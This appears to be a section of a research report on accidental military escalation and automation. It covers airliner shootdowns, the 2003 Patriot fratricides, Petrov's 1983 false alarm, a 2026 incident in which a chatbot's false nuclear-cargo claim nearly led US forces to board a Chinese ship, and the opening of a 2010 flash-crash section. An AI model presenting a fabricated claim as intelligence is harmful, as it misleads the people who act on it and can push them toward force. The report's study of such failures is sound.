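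For three days, Iranian officials blamed an engine fire or another technical problem. A spokesman for the armed forces called reports of a missile "psychological warfare", and the head of civil aviation said he was certain that no missile had hit the aircraft. But the pilot of an Iranian airliner had told the control tower at the time that he could see missiles, and workers were clearing the wreckage with bulldozers before foreign investigators arrived. On 9 January, The New York Times published a video of a missile exploding in the sky, and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile. Iran then admitted that its forces had fired through "human error".

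After the admission, crowds gathered at universities in Tehran on 11 January, at first to mourn, but they soon accused officials of lying and demanded that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, resign. The protests spread to other cities and lasted several days. Less than a week earlier, huge crowds had turned out to mourn Soleimani. People were already angry at the government because its forces had killed hundreds of demonstrators in November 2019, but the denial gave them a new and specific reason to accuse it of lying.

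### Why no war followed

All three shootdowns happened during serious confrontations, but none led directly to a war. This is evidence against the scenario, though perhaps weaker than it seems.

The loss of an airliner is unlikely to trigger a hasty reply, because it does not weaken a country's armed forces. The government can wait for the facts without fearing that the delay will leave it worse off. In the terms of the patrol boat case, B has lost civilians but none of its frigates.

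The injured governments also had little to gain from fighting. South Korea could not sensibly attack the Soviet Union. The United States had lost dozens of citizens on the same flight, but Reagan did not want a nuclear confrontation over it. In 1988 Iran was exhausted by its war with Iraq, and it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution about two weeks after the *Vincennes* fired. In 2020 most of the dead were Iranians or people with ties to Canada. The United States, which Iran was preparing to fight, had suffered no loss that required a response. If the same launcher had hit an American military aircraft that morning, the United States would have found restraint much harder.

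These cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how crews misidentify targets, but little about what happens when the victim is a rival's warship. They also fit Lebow's view that the number of deaths does not determine how dangerous an accident is.

A shootdown can still make later crises worse. In January 2020, Donald Trump threatened to strike 52 sites in Iran. Two days before Flight 752 was shot down, President Hassan Rouhani replied that Trump should remember the number 290, the death toll when the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran's leaders were still using that shootdown as evidence of American intentions 32 years later.

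### What denial did to trust

The Soviet and Iranian governments clearly harmed themselves by denying the shootdowns, because they then had to explain their lies as well as the deaths. Within days, the Americans could disprove the Soviet account with intercepted radio messages, and ordinary Iranians could disprove their government's account with phone videos.

Hiding evidence can also damage trust in governments that had no part in hiding it. While Moscow kept the flight recorders, charges of cover-ups over Flight 007 spread for ten years, as Sayle describes, and theories that the plane had been on an American spying mission persisted too. Releasing the recorders in 1983 would have settled much of the dispute.

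A late admission restores little confidence if the same state controls the investigation. Speaking for Canada's Transportation Safety Board, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) said in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* that the misaligned radar was a plausible explanation but that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's investigators had treated military activities as outside their remit, so their report did not explain how the misalignment happened, why communications failed or what the Revolutionary Guards had changed since.

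The American case is weaker evidence that honesty protects trust. The Pentagon admitted the shootdown at once, and most Americans stood by the captain. Stars and Stripes' *Captain's action backed widely* (1988) reported a poll of 646 people taken two days after the shootdown, in which 75% thought he had been justified in firing and a majority held Iran more responsible than the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Pilot ‘More at Fault,’ 6 of 7 Americans Believe* reported a poll of 2,277 people taken shortly before the Democratic convention in July. Respondents blamed the Iranian pilot over the American captain by six to one, and most opposed paying reparations to the families.

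Both polls came before the Pentagon corrected its account in August. People were judging the captain on the earlier account, in which he had fired at a diving aircraft outside its air corridor. The polls therefore show that the public accepted a partly false account that favoured its own side, but they don't measure opinion after the correction.

Trust in the weapon also survived, at least partly because the crew took the blame. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that naval leaders had feared for the reputation of the already controversial Aegis until leaked findings suggested the sailors were at fault. Blaming a crew would be harder with an autonomous weapon, since there might be no operator whose misreading could explain the shot.

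The prompt American admission did little to persuade Iranians that the 1988 shootdown was an innocent mistake. Reactions at home in 1988 and 2020 are also hard to compare, because the US Navy had killed foreigners while Iran's forces had killed many of their own citizens. Denial clearly made matters worse for Iran's government in 2020, but the victims' nationality probably explains some of the difference.

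### Would better automation have helped?

On the *Vincennes*, the computer was right about the airliner's altitude and the crew was wrong, which can make people seem to be the problem. The US Department of Defense investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from his combat system. The officers trusted their colleagues over their screens, which was almost the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

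Crowe was more cautious. He pointed out that Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, and that its sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. He doubted that correct altitude reports alone would have changed the decision, because a climbing aircraft at that range could still have attacked. But the regional commander, General George Crist, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal.

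The case for improving how the system presented its data is stronger. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, says an engineer named Matt Jaffe argued in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The developers left it out, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, if necessary on a scratch pad, during combat. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which the navy reviewed a written specification and gave its comments in a single meeting of a few hours. It also says the system should at least have alerted the crew when it changed a track number.

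For Flight 007, the most useful automation would have been a clear cockpit warning that the autopilot was still following a compass heading. Better identification software might also have shown the Soviet command centres that they were following a Boeing 747. But the Soviet officers had two hours in which to radio the airliner and did not try. A machine would have helped only if its designers had required it to attempt contact before attacking.

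In Tehran, better target recognition alone might have done little, because the misaligned launcher would have given it the wrong direction. Simpler measures look more promising, such as an automatic alignment check or a direct feed of civilian flight data. Civilian controllers had asked the military to clear Flight 752 about 20 minutes before take-off, so somebody in Iran's armed forces should have known that an airliner was leaving. Iran's rules required a second person's approval to fire, but nothing in the launcher enforced them. A lock that prevented a launch without the coordination centre's approval would also have stopped the operator. But it would make the launcher useless in a real attack whenever communications failed, which is when a military is most tempted to let it fire on its own.

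The opposite claim, that a more autonomous weapon would have fired sooner, is also plausible. In Tehran, a launcher that had the same wrong data but was authorized to fire on its own would not have waited 20 seconds for a reply, as the operator did. Over Kamchatka, an automatic missile battery programmed to destroy any intruder might have attacked Flight 007 long before it reached Sakhalin.

The *Vincennes* offers the clearest comparison because Rogers had announced in advance that he would fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft did not turn away. It did not, but he held fire until it was 10 miles away. At roughly 370 knots, the airliner took a little over a minute and a half to cover the 10 miles in between. A machine following his stated rule would have fired that much earlier, even with accurate altitude data, unless someone had also programmed it to hold fire on a climbing aircraft.

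## Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire with or without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The computer was wrong and the crews believed it, so these shootdowns match the first step of the scenario more closely than the *Vincennes* case, where the crew got the plane's altitude wrong even though the computer had it right.

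### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

When a battery's radar finds an object, a computer in the control station compares the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria and labels it as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends a radio query known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which allied aircraft should answer automatically with a code. After a launch, the control station can correct the missile's course by radio until the missile's own radar picks up the target, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

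The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop". John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to an earlier system called Safeguard. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Safeguard's job was to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there is far more traffic that could be mistaken for a missile.

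Patriot crews were initially instructed not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous targets badly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each stage of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army was very pleased with the results. By 2002, automatic mode was the default in the Army's official guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

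### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The IFF query got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

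The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also carried a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it.

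The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, regardless of its computer's mode. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the Patriots' locations into account.

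The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, took a similar view of the crew. It found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

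According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita likewise note that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a person to approve each shot is therefore weak protection if that person has only the computer's label to judge by.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

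On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported his jet to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone more confident.

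The matching tracks from the two batteries should probably have raised doubts about the target. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close together, following the same aircraft, could produce false ballistic missile tracks. If so, the same interference could have misled both batteries, and their agreement was not independent confirmation. Hawley believes that the Patriot missile was fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist, searched with its own radar and found White's jet.

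The accounts differ on who decided to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered two launches. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, but he did not know, or had forgotten, that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley also says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation may not have been followed.

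If Hawley is right, the F/A-18 shootdown was an unintended engagement in the strict sense that nobody at the command centre meant to launch at that moment. On his account, the precaution that commanders added after the first accident helped to cause this one.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success.

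The batteries engaged 11 targets in all, nine missiles and two allied aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was against an ally. The error rate looks much lower when measured against all coalition flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, and the batteries shot down roughly one in 20,000.

Both figures are correct. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny chance of mislabelling an aircraft can produce about as many false alarms as real attacks. An operator who has watched the computer label thousands of aircraft correctly has good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it reports a missile.

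The board blamed poor IFF equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operating procedures that were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to conditions over Iraq. The IFF problem had shown up in many training exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control.

### Three explanations

In his theory of normal accidents, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some complex, fast-moving systems will fail because of unforeseen interactions, whatever their owners do. People at the scene need freedom to deal with surprises, but a fast system also needs tight central control, and an organisation can't easily provide both.

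The F/A-18 shootdown fits this well. Radar interference, a new standby rule and an ambiguous order were each manageable, but together they killed White. The Tornado shootdown fits less well because the hazard was foreseeable. *Machine Failing* cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had already shown that a Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or taught operators about it.

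A rival school studies what it calls high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These run dangerous technology with few accidents because their staff are experienced, look for signs of trouble and can depart from procedure when something seems wrong. Hawley thinks Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. After 1991 the Army gave its Patriot crews less training and experience, and it later criticised its own courses for teaching "rote drills". Hawley had warned about crews' reliance on automation in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

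In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that better crews would have helped much, because the crews had so little time and information. The British inquiry gives some reason to disagree. It thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew with more practice at handling false alarms might have waited. But waiting would have risked the crew's own lives if the target had really been a missile.

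Ding traces the shootdowns, like the *Vincennes* incident, to software development years earlier, when users could not try the contractors' software until it was too late to change the design. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding also describes the opposite failure, in which a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia missed a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. The system's timing had become less precise during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

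For contrast, he points to planning software that an Air Force team built with constant feedback from its users. When the number of flights overloaded the software during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This was one success over 17 days, in a task where an error was much less likely to kill anyone, so it is weak evidence that the same method would make missile batteries safer.

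Ding's account best explains the Tornado shootdown, since the overly broad criteria were a design choice and the danger was known. But it doesn't explain the late communications equipment and missing codes, which were failures by the military in the field. Normal accident theory better explains the F/A-18 shootdown, and the state of the crews helps explain why nobody caught either mistake.

The three accounts lead to different advice about a human on the loop. If Perrow is right, a supervisor will sometimes fail however good he is, so commanders should limit how much harm the weapon can do before he reacts. The high-reliability school would give the supervisor longer training, more years in the job and permission to doubt the machine. If Ding is right, much of the supervisor's power depends on choices made long before he starts supervising the weapon. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger*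 (2026) also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes that the military certify such systems before awarding contracts.

Hawley is the most pessimistic about human supervision. He argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that almost never fails and then stepping in at the right moment. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Even so, Hawley would keep automatic mode, because a crew approving each shot could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

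### Experiments on automation bias

Investigators blamed the 2003 crews' trust in the system partly on automation bias. Two experiments have since measured how readily people defer to a computer in a simple military task.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice might be right or wrong. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

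People changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people trust AI more than either ignorance or expertise does. But some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and very few participants were near the expert end of the scale. The result is a reason to worry about short courses that make humans on the loop comfortable with a system before they learn how it fails.

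Those participants were members of the public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

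Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds. The cadets were also more sensitive to how well tested the adviser was, which is what a commander would want.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and treats this as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, the expected total is about 1,560 easy rounds with advice, close to the 1,592 the paper counts.

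The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training was the cause. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and already knew more about AI.

The task also differed from a Patriot crew's in ways that probably made bad advice easier to resist. Participants saw the aircraft and formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado started with the computer's label and had no picture to check it against. The experiment tested only whether people act on wrong advice. A supervisor on the loop can also fail by doing nothing while the weapon fires, which neither study measured. A survey that took the cadets about 12 minutes also can't reproduce a long, dull watch.

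### Later accidents at sea

US Navy crews have generally had a larger part in identifying targets than the Army's Patriot crews had, but they have made similar errors. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after months of missile attacks by the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen. The crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Both airmen ejected safely. A second missile from the cruiser missed another F/A-18 by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

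Uncrewed boats have failed in a different way. In August 2025 Reuters reported that a drone boat under tow during a US Navy test had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the boat towing it and throwing that boat's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out. Reuters attributed the accident to a mix of software failure and human error. The drone boat did not attack anything, so the accident is little evidence of how such boats would choose targets. But it resembles Hawley's account of the F/A-18, because in both cases a machine acted when the people around it expected it to stay passive.

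### Why there was no crisis between allies

Britain had no reason to think that the United States had shot down the Tornado on purpose. The two countries were fighting the same enemy under a joint headquarters in Qatar, and British officers served in the American-led air command. The incident therefore did not lead to the second step of the scenario, in which the injured side mistakes an accident for an attack.

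The allies also shared their evidence. British investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses, and said they could not have reconstructed the shootdown so accurately without the US Army's help. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. In the patrol boat case, state B would have to ask a rival for the same kind of evidence, and A might refuse because it would reveal how its weapons work.

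White was an American killed by American forces, so his death could not have caused a dispute between governments. Early reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire had brought him down, according to CBS News.

One targeted pilot retaliated. Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, he assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. It belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange ended there because each side soon learned who the other was. In a confrontation between rivals, learning this would not have ended the exchange.

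The people who had to fly near the Patriot lost confidence in it. Pilots already disliked the way its radars locked on to them, and after the second shootdown the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

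## Two machine errors that people caught: 1983 and 2026

In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. In the spring of 2026 a chatbot told an American analyst that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Both reports were false, and people realised this before anyone used force. Neither case involved an autonomous weapon, since the Soviet system could only give a warning and the chatbot could only answer questions. But both show how a machine's error can bring people closer to using force, and what can prevent that.

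### Five missiles that did not exist

Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left the country's leaders at most 15 minutes to decide how to respond. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union added early-warning satellites to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. The satellites watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The system, called Oko, entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

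Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at the Oko control centre near Moscow, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. His centre had to check the satellites' warnings before passing them on. A wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH", and the system rated the warning highly reliable (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). More warnings followed, until the computer had reported five missiles.

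Sunlight probably caused the alarm. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle. Its designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb more of the reflected sunlight. But that night the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line. Forden and colleagues think that clouds high above Malmstrom, where there was little air to absorb the light, reflected it into the satellite's infrared sensors. The computer misidentified it as the hot gas from a rocket.

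The number of reported missiles would then have grown because more clouds reflected sunlight. Each new warning seemed to support the one before, but all of them had the same cause. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same non-existent missile in 2003 may have misled their commanders in a similar way.

The explanation is still a guess, because nobody has established that the clouds were there. But the following year the Soviet Union apparently started using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, which fits the explanation. The backup viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

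### Why Petrov doubted the computer

Petrov had been trained to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also had no confirmation from radar or a telescope.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it may seem. If the radars gave 15 minutes' warning and the satellites gave 30, a real missile would not have appeared on radar until about 15 minutes after the satellites detected it. An empty radar screen in the first few minutes was normal whether or not the attack was real. The small number of missiles was a better reason for doubt, but it depended on an assumption about American strategy and would not have applied if the computer had reported 500 missiles.

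Petrov also had the advantage of knowing the system well. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, according to Russia Matters, and he regularly worked 12-hour shifts at the control centre to keep up with how it was running. He probably understood better than most duty officers how unfinished it was. Hawley thought the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked this kind of experience.

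Petrov told his commanders the alarm was false, although he could not be sure. He believed the investigators who later examined his conduct wanted to blame him rather than admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. If he was right, the next officer in his position had a good reason to report an alarm as real.

### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular version of the story, Petrov saved the world. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, says in *The Man Who Saved the World* that his decision may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) says he decided not to alert his superiors.

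Petrov's superiors probably already knew about the alert. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, told Korducki that any launch alert went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's account suggests that senior officers were calling him for more information. He was several levels below the people who could order a launch and could neither approve nor stop one.

Podvig also said "Nobody would've pressed the button" on the basis of that alarm. The air defence forces, the general staff and the political leadership all ranked above Petrov. If the leaders had believed the warning, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have given the launch order after receiving direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. False alarms were fairly common, and the Soviet military had procedures for checking them.

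The 2000 article was less reassuring, calling the incident "all but disastrous" and saying the arrangements for authorising a launch at the time were unclear. Podvig's later account is more specific and probably a better guide, but it describes how the process was supposed to work. In 2020, Iran's rules also required a second person's approval, but the operator who shot down Flight 752 fired without it.

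Petrov's judgement may still have mattered a lot. Soviet forces had shot down Flight 007 less than four weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an attack. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, they might have prepared their nuclear forces for launch. The United States might have noticed and done the same, which could have caused a dangerous crisis even if nobody in Moscow intended to fire first. Podvig himself thinks Petrov showed courage, because the Soviet military was very proud of its computerised system. But there is little support for the claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

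The 1983 case partly counts against the "one event" scenario. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory, so they lost little by waiting to see whether a warning was true. The crisis would then have been more stable than it is in the popular version.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The public learned of the report on 18 September from a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

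The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

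Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that the analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

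All of CNN's sources for the incident were anonymous, and some details have more support than others. The long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) make it possible to count the sources behind each claim:

| What CNN reported | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those four |
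| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

Some later accounts made this evidence look stronger than it was. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributed the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributed the two remarks in the last row to two different people.

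CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN's questions, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. Keating points out that CNN's article also does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials discovered the error.

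That last gap makes the incident hard to interpret. If officials always review the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the error had little chance of getting through and the military's safeguards worked, but if somebody happened to become suspicious while the aircraft were in the air, the United States was lucky. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

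### How close was a war?

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion and is probably too strong. American forces had not yet boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive expected that boarding it would have caused a serious diplomatic incident, with a wider conflict possible only in the wrong circumstances. Even the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade did not bring the United States and China close to war.

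A boarding could still have gone badly, especially if the crew had resisted and somebody had died. China would have been right to think that the United States had boarded the ship on purpose. In the patrol boat case, A can say that nobody ordered the shot. Here, American commanders would have had to explain that they had given the order because they believed a false report. Any conflict that followed would have been closer to inadvertent than to accidental escalation.

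### Time to check

The American military probably had much longer to check than Petrov, who had minutes. A cargo ship moves slowly and, unlike a nuclear missile, cannot destroy a city within half an hour. Unless it was about to reach port, American forces could have followed it while analysts rechecked the original intelligence. Yet, as with Flight 007, having time did not ensure that anyone checked early, and officials found the error only just before the operation.

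Some of the pressure may have come from how the military was adopting AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were being pushed to produce reports faster because of these tools. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without questioning it enough, and there was no single set of standards for verifying its output.

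TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If even one prompt in a million led to a false report that commanders acted on, there would be dozens of such reports. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had already occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but we can't tell from this how often they nearly caused an operation.

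A pause helps only if people use it to check independent evidence. Soviet officers could wait for their radars, which worked differently from the satellites and would not have been affected by sunlight on clouds. The American officials could compare the report with the intelligence behind it.

### Knowing where a claim came from

Petrov knew the warning came from a new satellite system, and he knew a lot about how it worked. The commanders in 2026 received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, a format that Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. The analyst had used AI to write up the claim, which made it look like the product of normal intelligence work and its origin harder to see.

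Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That seems to fit the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without enough checking. Defense One (2026) reported similar behaviour in research at Wharton, where people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. But automation bias explains the commanders' mistake less well. They seem not to have known at first that the claim came from a chatbot, so they were trusting the analyst and the usual reporting process.

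The analyst may not have been able to see much of the evidence either. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) warns that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that the conclusions are correct. A list of the documents the chatbot had used would have given the analyst something to check, even without a full explanation of its reasoning.

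This kind of failure can happen without AI. The false warnings before the Dogger Bank shooting came from human agents. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources or explain how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

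Labelling reports that rely on AI would help commanders decide which ones to examine. But the label would become less useful if most reports carried it, and officers would still need access to the original evidence and time to examine it.

### Errors that arrive before the weapon

The cargo ship incident also shows that making autonomous weapons themselves more reliable would not prevent every mistaken attack. Suppose A's patrol boat correctly identifies B's frigate, but A believes, because of a false intelligence report, that the frigate is about to attack. If A has instructed the boat to fire on it, the boat will work as intended and still kill nine sailors who posed no threat.

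Requiring human approval would not necessarily prevent this, because the officer approving the shot might have only the same false report to go on. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. A similar rule for boarding ships would have made no difference in 2026, because people were already making that decision.

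## The 2010 stock market crash and the argument for a flash war

Stanislav Petrov and the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship all had time to question a machine's report. In a flash war, automated systems would exchange attacks too quickly for anyone to question the reports. No war has clearly escalated this way, but people who worry about flash wars often point to the US stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and drove prices down by more than 5% in under five minutes.

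### How the programs drove prices down

Staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. In the morning, traders were offering to buy nearly $6 billion of the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. those offers had shrunk to $2.65 billion.

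At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. It left the sale to a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same number of contracts, done partly by hand, had taken the company more than five hours.

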